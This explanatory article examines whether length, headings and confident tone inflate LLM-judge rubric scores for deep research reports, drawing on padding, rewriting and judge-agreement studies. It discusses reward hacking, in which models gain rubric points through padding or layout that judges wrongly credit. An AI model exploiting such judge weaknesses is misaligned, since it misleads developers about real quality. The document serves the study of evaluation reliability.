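# Length, formatting and confident tone in the rubric grading of long reports

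## How is a report graded with a rubric, and when is its score inflated?

A rubric is a list of criteria with point values. A grader reads a text, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. The method comes from school and university exams, and it is now a common way to grade the long reports of deep research agents, which are language-model systems that search the web over many steps and write up what they find. These reports run from 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), according to *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Few of them have a single correct answer to check against, so graders use a list of what a good report should contain.

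Benchmarks rank systems by their average rubric score, and developers use the same kind of score as a reward when they train models. Both uses assume that the score reflects the report's content. If a writer could gain points by making the same report longer, adding headings or deleting every "probably", the ranking would partly measure presentation, and training would teach models to do the same.

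### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

Experts write some rubrics by hand. For each of 101 research requests, Sharma and colleagues had one person draft the request and its criteria, a second return them for revision until satisfied, and a third make final adjustments. The process produced 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, has 4,014 expert-written pass-or-fail criteria, an average of 19.8 per task.

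Such work is expensive, so other developers have a language model write the criteria from the request. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked and a vague one lets a wrong answer pass. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract recurring analytical questions from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. A typical expert report covered only about 54% of the questions found across reports of its type, so a rubric based on a single reference report could easily miss nearly half of what professionals look for.

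People can apply the criteria, but most large benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the report and gives a verdict on each criterion. Sharma and colleagues compared three LLM judges with nine human annotators on 303 reports. They measured agreement by macro F1, which averages over the types of verdict and reaches 1 when two graders always match. Agreement was 0.72–0.76 when a criterion could only be met or unmet, and 0.53–0.57 when graders could also answer "partially satisfied". LLM judges also disagree with each other. The two that Wang and colleagues used gave the same verdict on 85.4% of 81,469 criteria. They ranked the ten agents in much the same order, but one scored reports 8 points lower than the other on a 100-point scale, so an absolute score means little unless the judge is named.

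A grader can also grade without separate criteria. In pairwise grading, the grader reads two texts and picks the better one, while in pointwise grading the grader scores one text alone. Lin (2026) points out in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that much of the evidence that LLM judges favour longer answers comes from pairwise grading. That evidence may not carry over to points on a rubric.

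Pointwise grading can assess one broad quality or many narrow requirements. *DR³-Eval* (2026) does both on the same reports. Its judge marks each checklist item true or false, and separately gives a holistic score, a whole number from 1 to 10 for depth and quality of analysis. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, has the judge grade each criterion in a separate call, partly to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Length or a tidy layout could affect whether a judge gives a report's depth a 7 or an 8, because that judgment is much looser than checking whether the report names five affected industries.

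How loose a criterion is depends on what its author includes. Lin had language models grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then removed parts of the marking guide for twelve of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the grading. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 would mean interchangeable judges) and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Research reports seldom have an official answer, so the criterion itself has to state the expected answer.

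### From verdicts to a score

The usual formula, which the HealthBench family of medical benchmarks also uses, is:

score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points, clipped to between 0 and 1

Some criteria have negative points. They lower the top of the fraction when the report commits the fault, and they do not count in the bottom. Sharma and colleagues give a small case, a report on whether social media has done society more good than harm, with two ways of treating a partly met criterion:

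| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Met or unmet only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five domains of society | +5 | satisfied | +5 | +5 |
| Mentions a policy or regulatory response | +3 | not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket statements without citations | −4 | partially satisfied | 0 | −2 |
| Points earned | | | 5 | 3 |
| Score (out of 5 + 3 = 8) | | | 0.625 | 0.375 |

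The two scoring schemes turn the same verdicts into scores 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, only because one deducts two points for half a fault and the other deducts nothing.

A score is clipped to 0 when penalties outweigh credit. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. The answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids, missed criteria worth 10 and 8, and lost 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Its score was therefore −3 out of 25, or −0.12, which clips to 0. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, applies the floor only to the average over all tasks, so a negative score like this one would still lower the average. When a benchmark clips each score, the results don't show whether a poor report has got better or worse below zero.

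A presence criterion is met when the report contains something, such as a named law or a comparison with a competitor. An absence criterion is met when the report avoids a fault, such as a false or irrelevant statement. Most criteria in published rubrics are presence criteria. Whether a criterion adds or deducts points doesn't reliably show which type it is. The haemophilia answer, for example, lost its 10 points for an omission, which more text would have fixed. Phrasing also affects the score, as *PRBench* acknowledges. Suppose a report earns 12 of 20 points and avoids a particular fault. A rubric that deducts a point for the fault gives the report 12/20, or 0.60. A rubric that awards a point for avoiding it gives the report 13/21, or 0.62, and gives a blank page 1/21.

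*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rubric score as a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that a text includes. Redundant, unnecessary or even false text doesn't lower the score unless a criterion covers that failure. If the criteria check only whether content is present, lengthening a report can turn an unmet criterion into a met one and rarely does the reverse.

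Absence criteria could restore the balance, but judges seem to agree less about faults than about required content. Wang and colleagues' two judges had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.71 on whether the required content was present, but a median kappa of only 0.16 across ten general rules about flawed argument. One of the judges used a lower reasoning setting on the flaw rules, which may explain part of the gap.

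### Three reasons why a longer report scores higher

For example, a 1,000-word report might be graded on a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria, none of which concerns length, layout or tone. Each criterion is worth 100/20 = 5 points, so if the report meets 12 of them, it deserves 60 points. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) also weights its criteria equally.

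An editor now makes three versions, each from the original. One runs to 1,400 words, one has headings and bullet points, and one omits hedges such as "probably" or "the evidence suggests". Nothing else changes. Each version still meets 12 criteria, so an exact grader would give each of them 60. If a grader gives one of them 65, the extra 5 points are score inflation, because the grader has changed a criterion from unmet to met although the content stayed the same.

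Real rubrics are less clear-cut than this example. The checklist in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) has items on parallel headings, tables and dense paragraphs without formatting, so a better layout earns points that the rubric's author meant to give. Removing a hedge changes the claim itself, since the evidence may support "the drug probably lowers mortality" but not "the drug lowers mortality". For tone, "the same content" therefore has to mean the same facts, sources and conclusions, stated with a different degree of certainty. A higher score can also correct a grading error, if the grader overlooked a passage in dense prose and found it under a heading. The example excludes that case by assuming the original score of 12 was correct.

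A longer report may outscore a shorter one because it covers more of what the reader asked for. In that case the higher score is not inflated, since a rubric is meant to measure coverage. If the extra 400 words had supplied a missing comparison, the report would meet 13 criteria and deserve its 65. Wang and colleagues showed the link between coverage and score by deleting from each of 30 reports every passage that answered one chosen question. On the 27 of those questions that stayed in the final rubric, average completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 under the other. Scores barely changed on questions that shared none of the deleted text.

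Extra text can also give a lenient grader more to match to the rubric's criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 53,447 cases in which an LLM judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 36.0% of them, the text satisfied only some parts of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the text only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, the text covered the right topic or a related idea but didn't make the precise claim.

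Weak judges mostly err by giving too much credit. On medical answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 1.0%, compared with 4.4% and 3.0% for GPT-5. These were answers to single questions rather than long reports, so extending the result to padding (added text with no new relevant content) is an inference, though an easy one. The 1,000-word report has eight unmet criteria, each worth 5 points. If 400 words of on-topic padding raised the chance of wrongful credit on each by 5 percentage points, the report's score would be inflated by an expected 8 × 0.05 × 5 = 2 points.

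A grader may instead reward length itself, taking it as a sign of effort or depth. This also inflates the score, even if the added text resembles none of the criteria, because a good general impression can settle doubtful verdicts in the report's favor or raise a holistic score. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to wording in LLM judges of scientific peer reviews. Rewriting a review without changing its content shifted many scores systematically, though the direction varied, and one family of measures gave the rewritten reviews lower scores. Measures tied to concrete content, such as the number of actionable insights, were less affected than ratings of overall quality.

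### Why a correlation cannot separate them

Fuller coverage, loose matching and a preference for length can all make longer reports score higher, so a table of results doesn't show which is responsible. If scores rise by 5 points per 400 words, each extra 400 words could be meeting one more criterion, earning one more credit wrongly, or giving the grader a more generous impression. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports scored higher in their data, but could not tell whether fuller coverage or length bias was the cause. They called for experiments that vary length while keeping content constant.

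Lin's examination answers show that a correlation between length and score can be misleading. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Yet three of the six sets of answers averaged about 230 characters and the other three about 520, and the two groups earned nearly the same marks, 0.875 and 0.868 of the maximum. Lin concludes that longer answers to a question scored higher because they were more complete, and that the judges did not reward length itself. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is weaker because the short and long answers came from two different model families. If the family with longer answers wrote slightly worse ones, a modest bonus for length could have raised its marks to the same level, so the similar averages do not rule out inflation.

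Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the problem formally, for reward models (models that score a response, usually for training). Write S for the score. The observed comparison is

E[S | long] − E[S | short],

the average score of texts that happen to be long minus the average score of texts that happen to be short. The causal effect is

E[S(long) − S(short)],

where S(long) and S(short) are the scores of two versions of the same text that differ in length alone. The two quantities part ways as soon as long texts differ from short ones in anything else that affects the score. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that rates the sentiment of film reviews and should be indifferent to their length. When they selected reviews so that the long ones were more often positive, the observed comparison showed a large "effect" of length. Their estimate from rewritten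 reviews stayed near zero.

A controlled rewrite works the same way for rubric scores. The 1,000-word report and its 1,400-word version meet the same 12 criteria, so any average difference in their scores must come from loose matching or a preference for length. The type of padding can help distinguish the two. Repeated paragraphs give a grader nothing new to match, so a higher score after adding them suggests a preference for length. If the padding is new on-topic sentences without substance, either error could raise the score.

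One pair of grades proves little, because a judge can give the same report different grades. When Wang and colleagues had one judge regrade the same unedited reports, the average moved by 2.5 points, and they estimated the spread between repeated gradings of a single report at about 4 points. Four points is nearly the value of one criterion in the 20-criterion example, so an experimenter needs to use many reports and regrade the originals alongside the rewrites.

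Rewriting introduces a further error, because language models also change things they weren't asked to change. In one of Reber and colleagues' tests, the rewriting model also corrected typing errors, which alone raised a review's reward from −7.6 to −5.6. To correct for this, they rewrite the rewrite and compare the two, so that both versions have had the same kind of unrequested changes. In the running example, this means having a model lengthen the report to 1,400 words, having the same model cut that version back to 1,000, and comparing the two.

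The method assumes that a rewrite has the same side effects in either direction. This is plausible for typing errors but much less so for length, because a model may add facts when it expands a text and drop some when it shortens one. Before grading starts, someone should check whether the added 400 words meet any of the eight unmet criteria.

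## Do longer reports score higher, and is length the cause?

Longer reports usually score higher, but the strength of the link varies between benchmarks, and one large benchmark shows almost none. Wang and colleagues tested whether length itself raises scores by padding finished reports and grading them again. They detected no gain, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. It also left out on-topic padding, which is probably the kind most likely to mislead a grader.

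### How strong is the link?

Wang and colleagues used two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, to grade 980 reports by ten agents on 98 financial research tasks. Sharma and colleagues graded three commercial systems on 101 research requests. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) graded 800 reports, one from each of 16 systems on each of 50 tasks that domain experts had adapted from a difficult exam for language models.

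| Benchmark | Reports compared | Score | Link with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten agents on the same tasks, allowing for agent and task | Completeness, 0–100 | +9.2 points per log unit (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), +5.7 (GPT-6-luna) |
| Sharma and colleagues | One system's reports on different requests | Weighted rubric score, with half credit | r = 0.28 (Gemini), 0.25 (ChatGPT), 0.17 (Perplexity) |
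| Han and colleagues | 16 systems on 50 tasks, pooled | Average of five quality dimensions, 1–10 | r = −0.02, rank correlation 0.10 |

A correlation (r) shows how closely length and score move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't show how many points a longer report gains. Wang and colleagues give that figure, a length slope, which comes from a regression of the form

score = agent effect + task effect + β × ln(length) + error

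where β is the slope. The agent effect allows for some agents writing better reports on everything, and the task effect allows for some tasks being easier. The slope therefore shows whether a report that is long for its agent and task also scores high for its agent and task.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, equal percentage increases in length go with equal gains in score. Doubling a report's length goes with a gain of 9.2 × ln 2 = 6.4 points under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 5.7 × ln 2 = 4.0 points under GPT-6-luna. Lengthening the earlier example's 1,000-word report to 1,400 words would go with gains of 9.2 × ln 1.4 = 3.1 points and 5.7 × ln 1.4 = 1.9 points, respectively. Both gains are smaller than the 5 points for one criterion in that example, but large enough to change a ranking, because the agents in third to seventh place are within 1.5 points of each other under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash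 and 0.8 points under GPT-6-luna.

An agent that does more research might write a report that is both longer and better. To check this, Wang and colleagues counted the web pages each agent read. Within a task, agents that read more pages did write longer reports (r = 0.44), but adding page reads to the regression lowered the DeepSeek slope only from 9.2 to 8.6. The amount of browsing, measured this way, therefore explains little of the link between length and score. Page count is a crude measure, since one annual report can supply more useful material than ten news stories.

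The correlations Sharma and colleagues found are weak. Even for Gemini, length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores (0.28 squared). With 101 requests, the 95% interval around Gemini's correlation runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.45, so Perplexity's lower figure, which is not statistically significant, could differ from Gemini's by chance. Allowing half credit may strengthen the link slightly. When the judge could only mark a criterion met or unmet, the correlation fell to 0.21 for Gemini and 0.10 for Perplexity, but it stayed at 0.24 for ChatGPT.

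These correlations also mix length with the difficulty of the request. Gemini averaged 71.9 points on requests that needed a single step of reasoning and 66.1 on those that needed four or more. If harder requests also led to longer reports, difficulty would have lowered the scores of long reports, and the link between length and score within a single request would be stronger than the correlation. If requests that invite long answers had easier rubrics, the link would be weaker than the correlation.

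The three systems' average scores also rise with length. Gemini's reports averaged 7,519 words and 67.7 points, ChatGPT's 6,270 words and 66.4 points, and Perplexity's 1,829 words and 56.6 points. Gemini's reports were 4.1 times as long as Perplexity's and scored 11.1 points higher, or about 8 points per log unit. That falls between Wang and colleagues' two slopes, but a comparison of only three systems is weak evidence. Gemini's reports also differed from Perplexity's in more than length, averaging 111 citations to Perplexity's 31.

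Sharma and colleagues suspect that longer reports score higher mostly because they cover more, since each of their criteria checks for specific content. That argument isn't enough on its own, because the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied also checked specific criteria, and the weaker ones often gave credit for content that wasn't there.

### The benchmark with almost no link

Han and colleagues looked for length bias by correlating word count with score across all 800 reports. The ordinary correlation was −0.02, and the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the reports, was 0.10. The rank correlation is statistically significant because the sample is large, but it is very small.

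They then calculated a separate correlation for each task, in case some tasks favoured long reports and others short ones. The ordinary correlation was between −0.2 and 0.2 on 36 of the 50 tasks, and the rank correlation was in that range on 32. Of the other 14 ordinary correlations, ten were positive and four negative. Each task had only 16 reports, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The cluster around zero is therefore more informative than the result for any single task, although the 50 results are not fully independent because the same 16 systems wrote on every task.

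The analysis covers only five of the benchmark's seven dimensions. One of the two left out, information sufficiency, includes counts of claims, citations and references, which depend directly on length. For a count N, the score is

min(⌊(N − 1) / D⌋ + 1, 10)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The divisor D is 15 for claims, 10 for citations and 4 for references. A report with 60 counted claims gets 4 out of 10 on this measure. If it grew by 40% at the same density, it would have 84 claims and get 6.

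More supported claims can make a report better, but the claim count also includes sentences that only restate the report's own content, such as a recap in the conclusion. A writer could therefore gain points by adding summaries, even if the judge made no mistakes. The near-zero correlation applies to the ratings of the writing and analysis, and the benchmark's overall score may be more sensitive to length.

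### What happened when researchers padded the reports

Wang and colleagues chose 30 reports, written by three agents on ten tasks, and made two longer versions of each. One added 40% more text from reports on a different kind of research question, and the other repeated some of the original's paragraphs. Both judges graded the padded versions and regraded the unchanged originals. The table gives the change in points caused by padding, with 95% intervals, and the gain predicted by each judge's length slope.

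| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |
| Gain predicted by the slope, for 40% more text | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Regrading the originals made a large difference to the result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave the reports with irrelevant text 1.1 points more than the regraded originals, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with the originals' scores from the main run, the same reports appeared to lose 1.4 points for padding, but this judge's scores for the unchanged originals had also fallen by 2.5 points on regrading.

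The predicted gain of 3.1 points is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. It lies just inside the interval for irrelevant text, which ends at 3.2, and outside the one for duplicated paragraphs, which ends at 2.5. For GPT-6-luna, the predicted gain of 1.9 points lies inside both intervals. The slopes are also uncertain. The DeepSeek slope has a standard error of 1.7, so 40% more text could go with a gain of about 2.0 to 4.2 points. The experiment therefore makes a reward for padding of more than about 3 points unlikely, but a reward of 1 or 2 points would fit the results well.

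A larger experiment could settle this. The intervals extend about 2 points on either side of the estimate. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of reports, so narrowing them to 1 point would take about four times as many reports, or 120.

Deleting text had a much clearer effect than adding it. The deletions described earlier lowered the score on 20 of the 27 targeted questions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, and on 22 with GPT-6-luna. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text changed about as much as when the judges regraded an unchanged report. If the judges had strongly rewarded length itself, a shorter report should have scored lower on those questions too.

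### The missing test: empty text on the right topic

The repeated paragraphs and the text about a different research question contained little that the judges could mistake for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues' grading procedure also offers some protection, because the judge first selects the passages that bear on each question and then decides from those passages whether the report meets the detailed checks. The first step would probably discard most irrelevant text. The result may therefore not carry over to simpler procedures in which the judge reads the whole report before every verdict.

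Wang and colleagues say they didn't test empty text that was on the report's topic. Under one of their rubrics, a report on an oil and gas producer should compare the firm with named competitors on comparable measures. A padded report might include the sentence "The company's position relative to its peers is central to its long-term competitiveness." That sentence is on topic and uses the right vocabulary, but it doesn't compare the firm with any competitor. It would pass the first step, and a lenient judge might then give credit for it.

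Two features of the rubric make this harder. The judge has to cite a passage for every check it marks as met. Many required results also have a negative criterion describing a tempting substitute, such as an industry average instead of named competitors, and a report that offers the substitute gets zero for that result. But the judges seldom applied this penalty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applied it in 262 of 25,164 cases and GPT-6-luna in 151.

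The first author, a graduate student in finance, assessed 300 of the checks without seeing the judges' verdicts. The results suggest that the judges wrongly withheld credit more often than they wrongly gave it. The author marked 177 checks as met, while each judge had marked 150. The rates of agreement imply that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash withheld credit in 52 cases where the author would have given it, and gave credit in 25 cases where the author would have withheld it. For GPT-6-luna, the numbers were 56 and 29. The weak judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made the opposite error, giving credit wrongly, far more often.

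This makes loose matching a less likely explanation for the slope in this benchmark, but the evidence is limited. The author had helped design the benchmark. They also saw every passage that either judge had selected, which gave them more text to find an answer in. The sample included extra cases on which the judges disagreed.

Longer reports could also score higher because judges sometimes overlook correct answers. A report that gives an answer in the summary, the main text and the conclusion has three chances to get credit for it. The report would deserve that credit, but a concise report that gives the answer once would be more likely to miss it. If this effect were large, the duplicated paragraphs should have shown it, but they raised scores by at most half a point.

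### When a longer text carries more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied why LLM judges prefer longer answers in pairwise grading. They split the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a system's answer to a reference answer, into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In their controlled experiments, length affected the judge's choice by changing the information mass.

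If they are right, much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for information. But information mass measures how much information a text contains, and a reader may not need all of it. The irrelevant passages that Wang and colleagues added to their reports contained plenty of information on other subjects. A judge choosing between two answers without criteria might favor the one with that extra information, whereas a rubric credits only information that meets a criterion. This could explain why pairwise studies find a clear preference for length while the padding experiment found no detectable reward for it.

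Under this account, empty on-topic text should add little to the score because it adds little information. This depends on the judge recognising that the text is empty. A judge that mistakes a fluent paragraph for a substantive one will overestimate the information mass and reward the padding. A good experiment would therefore measure separately how much relevant information the added text contains and how much the judge gives credit for.

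Hu and colleagues also propose AdapAlpaca, a fairer way to calculate the win rate. It compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. For example, a 900-word answer would be compared with a reference of about 900 words instead of one of 300.

Matching reports by length removes the advantage of padding, but also the advantage of saying more. Suppose a 900-word answer covers nine useful points and a 300-word answer covers three. In a matched comparison, the longer answer gets no credit for the other six unless it beats another answer of about 900 words. This is fair if the reader has a fixed amount of time and wants to know which system uses it best, but less suitable if the reader wants the most complete report and doesn't mind the length.

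### Rankings of equally long reports

Wang and colleagues applied both approaches to their ten agents and got different results. When they used the regression to adjust for length, Claude-Opus-5.5 stayed in first place under both judges. Second place went to Mimo-V2.6-Pro under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and to GLM-5.3 under GPT-6-luna. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.73 between the original and adjusted rankings under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.87 under GPT-6-luna. About six of the 45 pairs of agents therefore changed order under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and about three under GPT-6-luna.

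The leader did less well when reports were matched for length. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of pairs of reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other. GLM-5.3 won 60% of its matched comparisons, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro 54% and Claude-Opus-5.5 only 52%, but the differences are too uncertain to rank the three.

The two methods measure different things. The regression uses every report but assumes the same slope for all agents and lengths. Matching doesn't assume this, but it used only 1,607 of about 4,400 possible pairs. Claude-Opus-5.5 wrote the longest reports on average, so its matched pairs would tend to come from tasks on which it wrote less than usual or its rival wrote more. A win rate also leaves out the margin, so an agent that wins by a lot and loses by a little can have a high average score and a win rate near 50%. Claude's lead may depend partly on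 the length of its reports, but the matched results can't show whether the extra length was better coverage or padding.

### Why do the benchmarks disagree?

The two studies' results differ partly because they compare different reports. Wang and colleagues adjust for each agent's general ability, while Han and colleagues pool reports from 16 very different systems, some with no web access and others full deep research agents. On the five quality dimensions in the length analysis, GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search averaged 7.0 out of 10, and OpenAI's deep research system averaged 6.3. Gemini, Claude and Qwen also did better without their deep research modes. Han and colleagues suggest that using a lot of outside material can blur a report's argument.

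Differences like these can hide a link with length. Suppose a system without web search writes reports of 2,000 and 3,000 words that score 7.0 and 7.2, and a deep research agent writes reports of 6,000 and 8,000 words that score 6.3 and 6.5. Each system's longer report scores higher, but across all four, longer reports tend to score lower. If the deep research agents in DEER wrote longer reports than the other systems, a pattern like this could have pushed the overall correlation towards zero. Repeating the analysis within each system would show whether it did.

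The scoring rules differ as well. Wang and colleagues' completeness score checks only whether the required analysis is present, so added text seldom lowers it. Sharma and colleagues' criteria also mostly reward content, but some deduct points for irrelevance or wordiness.

In DEER, the judge gives each of 101 items a score from 1 to 10. Of these, 66 concern coverage and 35 concern the quality of what the report contains, so weak extra material can lower the score. Experts also listed the essential content for each task, and a report that lacks any of it can't get a high coverage score, however much else it includes. Both rules should make padding less rewarding, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap these rules explain.

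The link between length and score also depends on the range of lengths in the sample. With a logarithmic slope of 9.2, going from 1,000 to 2,000 words is associated with a gain of 6.4 points, but going from 10,000 to 11,000 is associated with only 0.9. It makes sense for rubric scores to level off, because a report that already meets most of the criteria has few left to gain. A benchmark with mostly very long reports would then show a weaker link than one that includes short reports. But length alone doesn't explain the pattern in Sharma and colleagues' data, because Perplexity's reports were by far the shortest and had the weakest correlation.

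Scores also depend on the judge, even when the reports are identical. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash marked 56% of Wang and colleagues' checks as met, while GPT-6-luna marked 48%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores also rose more steeply with report length. The gap between the two judges' scores was larger for agents that wrote longer reports, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. The gap was 0.9 points above average for Claude-Opus-5.5, which wrote the longest reports, and 1.4 points below average for Kimi-K3, which wrote the shortest. Each of these two differences is only about as large as its margin of error, but the correlation across all ten agents is strong.

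Differences in coverage can't explain that pattern, because both judges graded the same text. At least one of them must make errors that depend on report length or something correlated with it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may inflate the scores of long reports, or GPT-6-luna may overlook more of what they contain and so score them too low. The padding experiment found no clear difference between the judges, but it couldn't have detected a difference of a point or so.

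## Do headings, tables and bullet points raise scores?

When LLM judges compare two short answers with the same content, most choose the one with headings, bullet points and bold text over the one in plain prose. The same preference could raise the score of a long report, but the experiments so far don't measure by how much. Some test bold text or lists separately, but none does this for headings or tables.

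### Markdown compared with plain prose

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran the most detailed of these tests, using 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same answer in markdown (a plain-text notation for headings, lists, bold text and tables) and in plain prose. Five LLM judges read each pair and chose one answer or called a tie. Soumik then gave them every pair again in reverse order, so that a habit of choosing the first answer wouldn't look like a preference for markdown.

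Style bias is a grader's preference for formatted text over plain prose with the same content. Soumik measures it as

b = share of verdicts for markdown − share of verdicts for prose

A judge with no preference gets 0, and one that always chooses markdown gets +1. If Gemini 2.5 Pro never called a tie, its score of +0.76 would mean it chose markdown in 88% of verdicts and prose in 12%. The table also gives the results of a human check on 30 of the pairs and a test of length.

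| Grader | Style bias | Markdown chosen, 30 pairs | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | −0.04 |
| Two human readers | – | 57% | – |

Four of the judges clearly favour markdown. GPT-4o may have no preference, because each style score comes from 100 verdicts and has a sampling error of up to about 0.2 in either direction.

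The preference for markdown varied a lot by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 of their verdicts on mathematics, but their scores on creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. GPT-4o leaned towards prose on creative writing (−0.45) and slightly on coding (−0.15). Soumik suggests that the judges may be recognising a real advantage, since lists and code blocks can make technical answers easier to follow.

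### Do human readers share the preference?

To check this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Four of the judges chose markdown on 73–97% of the same pairs. Soumik concludes that these four have a bias that readers don't share.

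That conclusion rests on only two people, one of whom had designed the study. The 95% interval around their 57% runs from about 44% to 70%, so Llama's 73% is barely outside it. The gap for the two Gemini models is much too large to be chance, at least for these readers. But 30 pairs are too few to show whether people, like all five judges, favor markdown more for mathematics than for creative writing.

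A larger human sample gave a different result for lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Following the method of Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question as a list, then rewrote the list as prose. The reward models tested chose the list in 89.5% of pairs. Three paid participants also judged each pair, and the majority chose the list about as often as the reward models did.

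The two studies may disagree because they used different comparisons and different participants. Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants compared plain sentences with lists, while Soumik's readers compared plain prose with a full set of markdown features. The instructions also told the paid participants to look closely at "the content and formatting", which could have led them to give the lists more weight.

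Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained their reward models to disfavour lists. Disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs, because the models' original preference for lists had roughly matched that of humans. Removing every preference for formatting can therefore make a grader worse at predicting readers' choices.

Readers' taste in layout is irrelevant to most rubric criteria. A grader checking whether a report names five affected industries should reach the same verdict whether they appear in a list or in a sentence.

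### The same judges on longer answers

Soumik's length test covers some of what the padding experiment on financial reports left out, because the added text is on topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers with detail and elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The last column of the table is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

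Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred longer answers. With only 50 verdicts per judge, the sampling error can be nearly 0.3, so Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance. These figures contradict a line in the paper's list of main claims, according to which all the judges preferred the shorter answers. The figures are the better evidence because they are based on which answer was actually longer.

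In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the one without filler. A judge could choose the longer answer in these pairs for its content and still appear to prefer length, so the test does not measure only the effect of padding.

In a second set of 25 pairs, the judges compared complete answers, averaging 485 words, with versions cut to about 40% of their length. They chose the complete answer in 88–100% of cases. As in Wang and colleagues' deletion experiment, removing real content counted against an answer. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred longer answers in the expansion test, so a judge that can recognise a complete answer can still reward extra words.

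### Do better judge prompts reduce the preferences?

Soumik also varied the judge's instructions. Under the basic prompt, the judge gave a verdict with reasons. Under one alternative, it first analysed the answers step by step. A combined version added a rubric with five broad criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning) and had the judge make each comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. Soumik recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed.

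Step-by-step analysis reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The combined version helped much less, with style bias at 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.35 for Llama, and a slight rise to 0.73 for Claude. Reversing the order of the answers alone changed style bias by at most 0.06, as expected, since the judges showed almost no preference for the first or second of two identical answers.

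No prompt reduced the preference for length for every judge. With step-by-step analysis, GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. With the combined prompt, Llama's rose from +0.44 to +0.56. This may be because a judge that lists each answer's merits finds more to list in the longer one.

Soumik's main result is that judges agreed with people more often under the combined version. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers that people had also judged, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. But Claude's style bias didn't fall at all, so better agreement with people isn't evidence that a judge has stopped rewarding layout.

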